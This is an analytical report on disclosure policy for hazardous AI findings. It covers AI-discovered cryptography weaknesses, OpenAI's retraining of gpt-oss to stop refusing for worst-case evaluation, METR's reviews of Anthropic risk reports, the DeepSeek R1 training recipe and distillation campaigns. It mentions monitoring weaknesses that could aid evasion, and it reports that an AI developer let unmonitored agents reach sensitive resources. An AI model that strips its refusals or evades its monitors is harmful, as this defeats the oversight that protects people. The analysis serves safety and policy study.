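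The agencies had practical reasons to warn people before an attack became a widespread threat. Adversaries already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, so every month of delay adds to what they may eventually read. Organisations may also keep equipment they buy now for its whole working life, and replacing it is expensive. In June President Trump had ordered agencies to finish the transition by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

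On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave some of the missing details. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

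They have restricted access to the findings and are keeping the methods and exact discovery dates secret. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Outsiders could not check any of this. The best independent support came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid. A zero-knowledge proof might have let anyone verify the claim, but it would have had to name the system the attack breaks.

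The announcements confused people. The three agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged immediate action. The two positions are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and operators have to start long before anyone can carry out an attack. But readers could not judge the urgency without details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. That week, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and shares in security companies rose sharply.

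Some of the alarm began before the official warning. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces much of the early talk to an apparent misreading of Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had criticised the delay over the lattice papers. Aaronson had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major discoveries, some of which would break cryptography in use. After the warning, experts had to explain that they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Saying nothing until the transition was complete would therefore probably not have kept people calm.

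It is unclear what would end this restriction. The companies have set no date for publishing the methods, and two of them have already made such discoveries independently, so others may well do the same. If the secret lasts one year on average and its chance of getting out each month stays constant, it has about a 56% chance of lasting the seven months until Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own transition. It has only about a 2% chance of lasting the roughly four years until US agencies must have moved their most important systems.

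The methods would still be unsafe to publish after the old systems were replaced. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who recorded traffic in 2026 could use the methods on it in 2031, even if every system had changed by then. The new standards protect only messages sent after the switch. A team with such a finding should therefore base its release date on how long the old messages stay sensitive, as well as how long the transition takes.

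### What a warning alone gives away

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the secrecy and wanted the researchers to publish their findings or at least name the affected algorithms. Whether naming them would help depends on how much more defenders would learn and how much attackers can already work out from the warning.

Readers can work out quite a lot from the official statements and advice. The statements revealed that an attack exists, that unreleased AI models found it, that it concerns mathematics and that the post-quantum standards are safe. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of national security systems to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It did not describe any of the listed methods as broken, and none was approved for those systems anyway.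 But officials can hardly recommend a safe replacement without hinting at what is unsafe.

By the next day, Filippo Valsorda, a well-known cryptography engineer, had guessed that the most common elliptic-curve systems, which use 256-bit keys, were broken or much weaker than people had thought (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He thought RSA and a larger elliptic curve might be acceptable for the time being. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no sudden progress in building quantum ones. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed this.

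People who know the secret can narrow the search further. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who acknowledged that he had been in a briefing and could not give all the details, but told readers to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Even a deliberately broad remark like this is more useful to an attacker than an outsider's guess, because it comes from someone who knows the answer.

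Suppose searchers would otherwise divide their effort equally among eight systems, and a warning rules out six. Each of the remaining two then gets four times as much effort, even before the publicity attracts newcomers. If an official named the right one, the effort on it would double again. With these invented numbers, most of the narrowing happens before anyone names the system. In reality, naming it might add even less, because RSA and elliptic curves protect so much traffic that intelligence agencies surely study both already.

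Defenders could gain more from a name. A hospital or bank may run hundreds of systems and be unable to replace them all at once, so it needs to know which are most exposed. Without official confirmation, it may act on a wrong guess. An operator who read both Prince's advice and the NSA's guidance would have good reason to wonder whether RSA was also at risk or was a safe temporary alternative. Only companies that had been briefed could set their priorities without guesswork.

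There is a reasonable case against Buterin's position. Switching to the post-quantum standards protects all of the older systems that might be affected, so defenders can start without knowing which one is weak. Naming the algorithm would also confirm what others can only guess, and could cause a run on any cryptocurrency that depends on it. Anil Madhavapeddy's experience with a software flaw suggests that a hint is more useful to an attacker who can set AI agents to work on it.

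The argument for naming the algorithms seems stronger here than the argument for withholding them, at least once experts had publicly guessed which they were. Attackers who follow the field can read the same guesses, and a mistaken guess would mostly hurt defenders. This reasoning does not extend to publishing the methods, which would help people read traffic they have already recorded.

Naming the weak system matters most when its users can protect themselves straight away. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the Ethereum blockchain itself and ordinary wallets were safe. No one has established a connection with the AI companies'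 discoveries. A vague warning would have been useless because users had to know which money to move. But the announcement also gave thieves a place to look, so users had to hear the news and withdraw their money before thieves could take it.

CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. These reports would help cryptographers decide what to trust. They could also give an unintended warning, because if a company regularly lists the systems that held up, readers will notice when a popular one is missing. A company that publishes these reports should do so on a fixed schedule and decide in advance how to treat systems still under investigation, so that one omission does not reveal the result.

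### Matching the form to the finding

A team can use several of these forms in turn if it starts with the most restrictive, because it cannot limit access to information that is already public. The Paraphrase Project briefed defenders, waited for the patches, published the paper and then offered the withheld data to approved scientists.

| Form | Who holds the rest | What ends the restriction | Findings it suits | How it fails |
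|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction until a countermeasure exists | Usually the authors | A working countermeasure, or a review date if none appears | One small, hazardous part that readers cannot deduce, such as a toxin's sequence | Readers fill the gap, or nobody can build the countermeasure without the missing part |
| Vetted access | An independent body with lasting funds | Declassification, tier by tier, as the risk falls | Data and code that a limited number of researchers need for further work | An approved user leaks the material, or the process deters honest applicants |
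| Defender-first window | The finder and the defenders it has briefed | A fixed date or a completed fix | Flaws that a few known people can repair quickly | Someone leaks or rediscovers the flaw first, or the fix takes too long |
| Warning that names the target | The finder and perhaps a government | Publication once users have protected themselves | Weaknesses that users can avoid at once, for example by withdrawing money | Attackers act on the name before users do |
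| Warning that does not name the target | The finder and a government | Often unclear, especially if old recordings stay sensitive | Weaknesses in widely used systems that share one known remedy and take years to replace | Experts guess the target, the public panics or ignores the warning, and defenders set the wrong priorities |

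## Publishing capability elicitation methods and evaluation results

The imaginary team's retraining method could help someone build a weapon. But safety evaluators need methods like it to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a model's ordinary answers don't always show what it can do.

### Why evaluators push models to their limit

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The version meant for release had scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score did not measure its knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology. The copy beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

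One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used a poor prompt, left out a tool the model needed or stopped too early. To support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, evaluators have to try about as hard as a capable attacker would, and readers need to know what they tried.

A full account of what evaluators tried also saves attackers work, even when it describes methods that failed. Wallace and colleagues tried having the model imitate successful solutions to hacking challenges, and letting it pick the best of several next steps. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points, so both attackers and other evaluators can now skip them.

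The harm also depends on who holds the model. If someone finds a way around the refusals of a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, the developer can retrain it, filter its answers or close the accounts of people who use the method, and the evaluator can wait for the fix before publishing. Developers can't fix open weights that people have already downloaded, so a published method keeps working on every copy, even after the developer releases a safer version. Methods invented years later will work on the old copies too, so a test of open weights before release covers only the methods known at the time.

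Some methods tested on hosted models also work on open-weight models. A trick for getting past one developer's refusals may stop working after the developer updates the model. But better software tools, or a better way of dividing a task among several copies of a model, can make many models more capable, and there is no flaw for the developer to fix. Evaluators should therefore ask whether their method would work on the best open-weight model, even if they only tested a hosted one.

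### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. The document sorts 18 kinds of information by who should see them. Its tiers include "trusted networks", meaning people such as government officials, selected researchers and other AI developers, and "private", meaning the few who need the information to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer. The forum says the tier for some items may change with the result of the evaluation.

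| Information | Usual audience | Marked as depending on the result? | The forum's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | No | State it without revealing a hazardous threat |
| Scientific domain | Public | No | Name the field in general terms |
| General evaluation methods | Public | No | Give the type of test and, for a benchmark, one example question with hazardous details removed |
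| Methods for public benchmarks | Public | No | Report in full |
| Participants | Public | No | Describe their expertise and training |
| Models tested | Public | Yes | Avoid pointing to an especially vulnerable model |
| Example tasks | Public | Yes | Publish only harmless ones |
| Method of analysis | Public | Yes | Give enough detail for readers to assess the numbers |
| Main findings | Public | Yes | Give accuracy and the general level of risk |
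| Results on public benchmarks | Public | No | Report in full |
| Limitations | Public | No | Include weak statistics and possible bias |
| Full threat models (who might do what, and how) | Trusted networks | Yes | Keep the gravest mostly private |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Trusted networks | No | Include sensitive or proprietary material where useful |
| Detailed analysis of results | Trusted networks | Yes | Publish some of it in general terms if safe |
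| Model enhancements | Trusted networks | Yes | Publish general principles at most |
| Specific vulnerabilities | Private | Yes | Share more widely after a fix or a set time |
| Training data used to improve biology scores | Private | No | Developers may disclose what they excluded |
| Private test datasets | Private | No | Share only with people who need them for a decision |

The forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish elicitation methods, which the forum calls "model enhancements". Many wanted evaluators to publish them so that others could interpret and reproduce the results. There was too little agreement to put the methods in the public tier, because publication might draw attention to dangerous abilities and help people misuse models. The forum suggests that evaluators could still publish how many hours they spent, or a general principle such as the use of tools.

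Readers can use the number of hours spent to judge whether the evaluators made a serious attempt, but publishing it can also be hazardous. If the imaginary team reports that its retraining took one afternoon, attackers learn that the safeguard is weak and that it is feasible to look for the method themselves. The team could give a broad range instead.

The forum gives 12 months as an example of a preset delay before evaluators might share specific vulnerabilities more widely. A year may be enough for a hosted model, since the developer will often have replaced the vulnerable version by then. A vulnerability in open weights is just as usable after a year, so publishing it then makes sense only if something else has changed, for example if newer open models give the same help without any special method.

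The forum also reports that some experts argue evaluators should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test that found no such ability reveals less hazardous information, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough. The first reason is weaker because a method that failed to bring out a dangerous ability in this year's model may succeed with next year's, so a reassuring result does not make the method safe to publish.

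### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues examined whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "High" in biology or hacking. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The researchers assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a similar model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made one copy as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking.

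The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. Training in hacking made little difference, and the model solved none of the simulated computer networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then released the original weights.

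Wallace and colleagues published their general approach, the scores and the methods that failed, but withheld the weights of the retrained copies. They acknowledged that their account might inform attackers, but judged that the benefits of openness outweighed this risk because they gave only high-level details.

However, the paper names several public datasets that OpenAI used to improve the model's biology scores and outlines how the company made some of its private training data. The forum's tiers would keep this information private, and OpenAI is a member of the forum. Publishing it probably did little harm, because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and others had already published ways of doing both. For the same reason, withholding the finer details probably did not protect much either.

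The result deserves moderate trust. OpenAI had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer, but it tried several approaches and reported their limits. It used fairly little training data and basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might elicit more capability from gpt-oss. It also compared the retrained model with rival open models that nobody had retrained, which makes the rivals look weaker than they would be if an attacker retrained them.

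Wallace and colleagues also warn about the comparison with rivals. If developers ask only whether a new open model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking reckless. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. A similar test of a more capable model could therefore find that it has reached High, and the developer would have to decide how much of that result to publish.

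### When silence gives the answer away

The forum marks 8 of its 18 items as depending on the result, and footnotes allow exceptions for two more. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This protects the details of one evaluation. But if developers publish details only when the results are reassuring, readers can learn something from a report that omits them.

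Suppose that a share *a* of evaluations give alarming results, and that developers always withhold the details of those. Suppose they also withhold the details of a share *s* of the reassuring ones, perhaps because they are busy or want to protect trade secrets. The chance that a report without details hides an alarming result is then

a / (a + (1 − a)s)

Suppose 10% of results are alarming and developers always withhold the details of those. If they also withhold the details of 10% of the reassuring results, a result reported without details has a 53% chance of being alarming. If they withhold half of the reassuring ones, the chance falls to 18%. If they publish details for every reassuring result, any result without them must be alarming. Publishing more of the evidence that a model lacks a capability therefore makes such claims easier to check, but it also makes the remaining omissions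 more revealing.

Readers might learn which model to attack, even though they would not learn how to misuse it. Leaving out the model's name does little to prevent this if the developer has just released a model and its earlier reports all named the model they covered. An official who notices the omission may also assume the worst about a report that is brief for ordinary commercial reasons.

A developer can avoid this by deciding what its reports will contain before it runs the tests. Each report might come out on a set date and always include the model's name, the overall level of risk, the effort spent on elicitation and the main limitations. The developer would always withhold the elicitation method from the public and always give it to the same outside reviewers. In the formula, *s* is then 1 for the method, and readers learn nothing from its absence.

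A rule that withholds the same details from every report has to be strict enough for the most alarming result, so the public loses harmless details from all the other reports. Outsiders would use those details to check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Without them, outsiders have to rely on the reviewers. The rule also leaves the level of risk visible. Attackers can infer from a rating of High that the model is worth trying, but governments and customers need to know the rating, and the developer of a hosted model can strengthen its safeguards before the report comes out.

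Developers can also get around a fixed format by skipping a test they expect to go badly or by delaying the report. The rule therefore has to specify which tests they will run and when they will publish, as well as what each report contains.

The imaginary team is in an easier position. It publishes no regular reports, so nobody will notice a missing one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

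Outside reviewers who can read the withheld material can tell the public whether it matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument using the report's internal version.

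They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

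So the omission had changed what public readers understood. Anthropic may have had a good reason for it, since details of how a monitoring system fails can help someone evade the system. But it could have stated that its monitoring had weaknesses the public version did not describe. Readers instead learned this from a review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic had the right to veto. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review. If it had vetoed the review, readers might never have known it existed.

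Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several admissions in Anthropic's risk report, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had once let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. A company that publishes such admissions is less likely to be hiding all its bad news. But Zvi's favourable view of the report still depends on Anthropic not having silently left out something worse.

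METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had better terms, which let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This mattered because, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

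METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Labelling omissions is much better than leaving them unmarked, because readers know how much of the argument they have to take on trust. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of an accurate public statement that can still mislead readers. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa is a consultant who writes critically about AI, but METR supports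 the concern in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Publishing the rounded estimate with its uncertainty would probably have given competitors no technical help. A reviewer can catch this kind of omission only by seeing both versions. METR also had this access in an earlier review, when it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

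A standard statement about redactions could make these reviews easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that, apart from the cases noted in the text, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. If every review included such a statement, readers would not take it as a sign of trouble, and a reviewer who could not honestly sign it would have to explain why.

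### Legal duties to publish

California already requires something similar. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the full text for five years. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

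The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a voluntary code of practice covers publishing those assessments. Developers who sign the code promise to publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

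These rules make unexplained gaps harder to defend, but neither California nor the European code prescribes how much detail on elicitation a summary must contain, so developers can still write longer summaries when the results are good. Readers may also struggle to tell whether the explanations for redactions reflect safety or business concerns. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions could be either, since information that speeds up other AI developers is a trade secret and may also be a hazard.

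## Publishing training recipes

Training recipes, which let readers train a capable model of their own, are the information most likely to speed up other AI developers. The case of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, is a good test of how far the lessons of H5N1 apply to recipes. OpenAI withheld its recipe for them in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published one four months later.

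### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

The announcement left out the method but gave strong hints about it. It said that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a model earns rewards for good results. The training improved the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Results kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for training and gave the model longer to think. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked, roughly what it involved and that more computing power would help.

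OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage and safety. On safety, it argued that staff might one day check the raw reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating someone. This check works only if OpenAI does not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, which leaves the reasoning unpolished, and OpenAI did not want to show that to users.

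DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explained the training. Nobody outside the company can say how much the o1 announcement helped. DeepSeek had introduced R1's central algorithm in a mathematics paper early in 2024, months before o1, so it was already close, though o1 may have shown it where to spend its computing power. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) credits R1 with making the algorithm popular.

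### How the R1 recipe works

The core of the recipe is a short loop:

1. Give the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass certain tests.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts.
3. Score each attempt automatically, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning in the required format.)
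4. Compare each score with the group's average, and adjust the model so that attempts like the better ones become more likely.

The comparison in the last step uses a single formula. If attempt *i* earns reward r, its "advantage" is

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the questions have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails but not so hard that it always does.

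Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate how well an attempt was going. That model was typically as large as the first, so dropping it roughly halves the memory and computing needed, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

DeepSeek first applied the loop to a model called R1-Zero, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers and check its own work. R1 itself went through further stages of training that made its answers more readable and helpful.

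A competent engineer could remember all this after one conversation. Carrying it out takes far more, including a strong model to start from, software for training on many chips at once and a large supply of questions. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, but it said the key ingredients were hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, none of which is secret.

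The method spread quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, as saying in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described training on checkable answers as the dominant way to turn a language model into a reasoning model. Other researchers have made the algorithm more stable at large scale and applied it to small models that search for information. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) extends it to tasks without checkable answers by taking the reward from a model from a different family.

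### Comparing the recipe with the bird flu papers

Anyone who followed Fouchier's method would have made a dangerous altered virus, whereas R1's recipe produces a model that is better at mathematics and programming, which someone would still have to put to harmful use. DeepSeek warns in its ethics statement that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous plans, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training could remove a public model's safeguards.

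The R1 paper would easily have passed the US biosecurity board's test for direct and near-term misuse. But a general recipe contributes a little to many kinds of misuse and to every later model that uses it. A test for direct misuse doesn't count these contributions, even if they add up to a lot.

Few laboratories could have made an airborne H5N1 virus in 2012, but many more teams were close to DeepSeek's result when R1 appeared. By then, OpenAI had a working method, another group had published a recipe for training on checkable answers, and DeepSeek's own algorithm had been public for almost a year. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the similarly trained Kimi 1.5 in the same month as R1. The leading companies would therefore have had reasoning models soon even if DeepSeek had published nothing. The paper probably made more difference to smaller groups, which could copy a proven method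 instead of searching for one.

Using the H5N1 method requires a specialised laboratory and people with years of practice, while using R1's mostly requires computing power, which anyone with enough money can usually rent. Scientific American reports that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek had released the base model too, so a follower could start from it and spend only the $294,000, well below the million dollars that OpenAI assumed an attacker might spend on retraining gpt-oss.

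Governments can still limit the use of a training recipe after publication by restricting access to advanced chips, which the most capable models need in large numbers. They have no equally simple way to limit work on a published virus. Chip controls slow the use of a recipe to build the most capable models, but they do little to stop someone from using it to improve a small model.

Defenders can't patch a training recipe as they would a software flaw. They can only strengthen whatever a more capable model might attack. But unlike the bird flu method, the recipe also gives them a better tool for doing so. OpenAI reported that teaching o1-preview to reason about its safety rules raised the share of safe answers to a difficult set of harmful requests to 93%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. That benefit disappears if someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it to ignore the rules.

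Commercial motives make the AI case harder to judge. A flu researcher who withholds a paper gives up credit, so a claim that the work is too dangerous to publish is fairly believable. A leading AI company that withholds a recipe protects its lead, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have withheld the recipe for safety alone. A company trying to catch up may gain more from publishing. R1 brought DeepSeek worldwide attention, and people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025. A recipe that several companies know will therefore stay secret only as long as they all expect to profit from secrecy.

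So the lessons of H5N1 carry over only in part. Nobody could recall the R1 paper or the bird flu papers, and in both cases rivals learned from the announcement that the result was possible. Review also came late for R1. DeepSeek added details about the model's safety at the request of a journal's reviewers, eight months after releasing the weights. But the harm from a general training recipe is less direct, more teams are close to finding one themselves, and its benefits are much broader. Withholding one would probably delay others by months, which is worthwhile only if someone uses that time to prepare. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a recipe that is far ahead of everyone else's, needs little computing power, or mainly improves a hazardous skill such as designing viruses.

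### What leading laboratories publish

Google DeepMind used to publish much of its research openly. The Financial Times article *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (April 2025) reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important generative AI papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The scientists who described the policy said the embargo was meant to protect the company's competitive position. OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted less than six months, so an embargo of that length could cover most of the period in which a new method is valuable.

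Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment, while OpenAI combined commercial and safety reasons when it hid o1's reasoning.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, algorithm, reward rules and many of its training settings, but not the data. It said it released smaller versions to give more people access to powerful AI that uses less energy, and hoped they would help researchers understand and build better reasoning models. Usage figures suggest that openness has also benefited Chinese companies commercially by helping them find users. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, where four of the five most used models in early September were Chinese. However, the article appeared in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese state, and OpenRouter is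 only part of the market.

Lewis Tunstall, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face and reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, argues for publishing on safety grounds. He told the journal's reporter that if companies share little about how they train their models, outsiders will find it very hard to judge whether the models are risky. Knowing how a model was trained gives evaluators a better idea of what to test. Sharing the details with only a few trusted evaluators could also serve this purpose, but other researchers could not check their judgment.

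### How withheld recipes escape

Researchers who leave a company remember its ideas, even if its code stays secret. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent (Fortune, 2026). A confidentiality agreement may stop them from taking files, but they will probably still remember that a certain reward worked. Zeki's researchers also think that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. If so, strict secrecy could lead some of the people who know its unpublished methods to leave.

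A company that sells access to a model also reveals something in every answer, because a rival can train its own model on those answers. This practice, called distillation, can copy some of the original model's abilities without revealing the recipe. In November 2024, about two months after o1's release, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on o1's answers. They selected about 5,000 answers and added translations to make 10,750 examples in two languages. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how distillation has since spread from universities to industry. It also says that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and still requires advanced computing power.

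*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of making distillation the core of their strategy. It describes millions of requests since late 2024, many sent through intermediaries that hid their origin. Some of the requests aimed to extract the models' chains of thought, which OpenAI had hidden partly for competitive reasons. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three months before the advisory. If that is right, distillation can transfer abilities faster than most rivals could rediscover a recipe.

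The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, the model R1 is built on. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek had already told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by those models. Tunstall could not completely rule out copying, but he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggest that the recipe is good enough without it. These attempts are better evidence about the recipe than either government's statements because they tested the method.

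China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory gave no evidence for its accusations. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that neither the ministry nor, as far as anyone knows, the companies had answered the specific allegations. Readers cannot check those allegations themselves.

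The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views imply that once a model is on sale, hiding its recipe does not fully protect its abilities.

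The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm innocent users, because a company that wrongly suspects a customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so. A safety researcher who sends thousands of unusual requests, for example, might look a lot like a distiller.

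### Proposals for state review before publication

If companies cannot or will not keep dangerous recipes secret, governments could check AI research before anyone publishes it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how this might work as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He lists 28 ways countries could check that others were keeping to a ban on certain research, but does not propose which research to ban.

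Under one proposal, organisations and researchers whose work is close to forbidden research would submit their results to an inspection authority before publishing. Automated classifiers could do much of the reading to save time. A related measure would have researchers register their plans in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Registration would catch accidental violations early and make it harder for someone who skipped the process to claim an honest mistake. Scher cites the American laws on nuclear secrets and secret patents as precedents for review.

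Banning frontier research could keep recipes secret for much longer because fewer people would be looking for them. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the rate of discovery fell in proportion and nobody leaked anything, rivals would need between about 3 and 33 years to find a recipe they would otherwise find in four months. But Scher calls his estimate speculative, and AI systems able to do the research themselves could replace the missing people.

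Secret research would be hard to find. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. Nobody can reliably find every set of eight chips in the world. A government running a secret project would not submit its papers for review, and a defiant researcher could post a method online from a country outside the agreement. As Scher notes, algorithmic secrets are also hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

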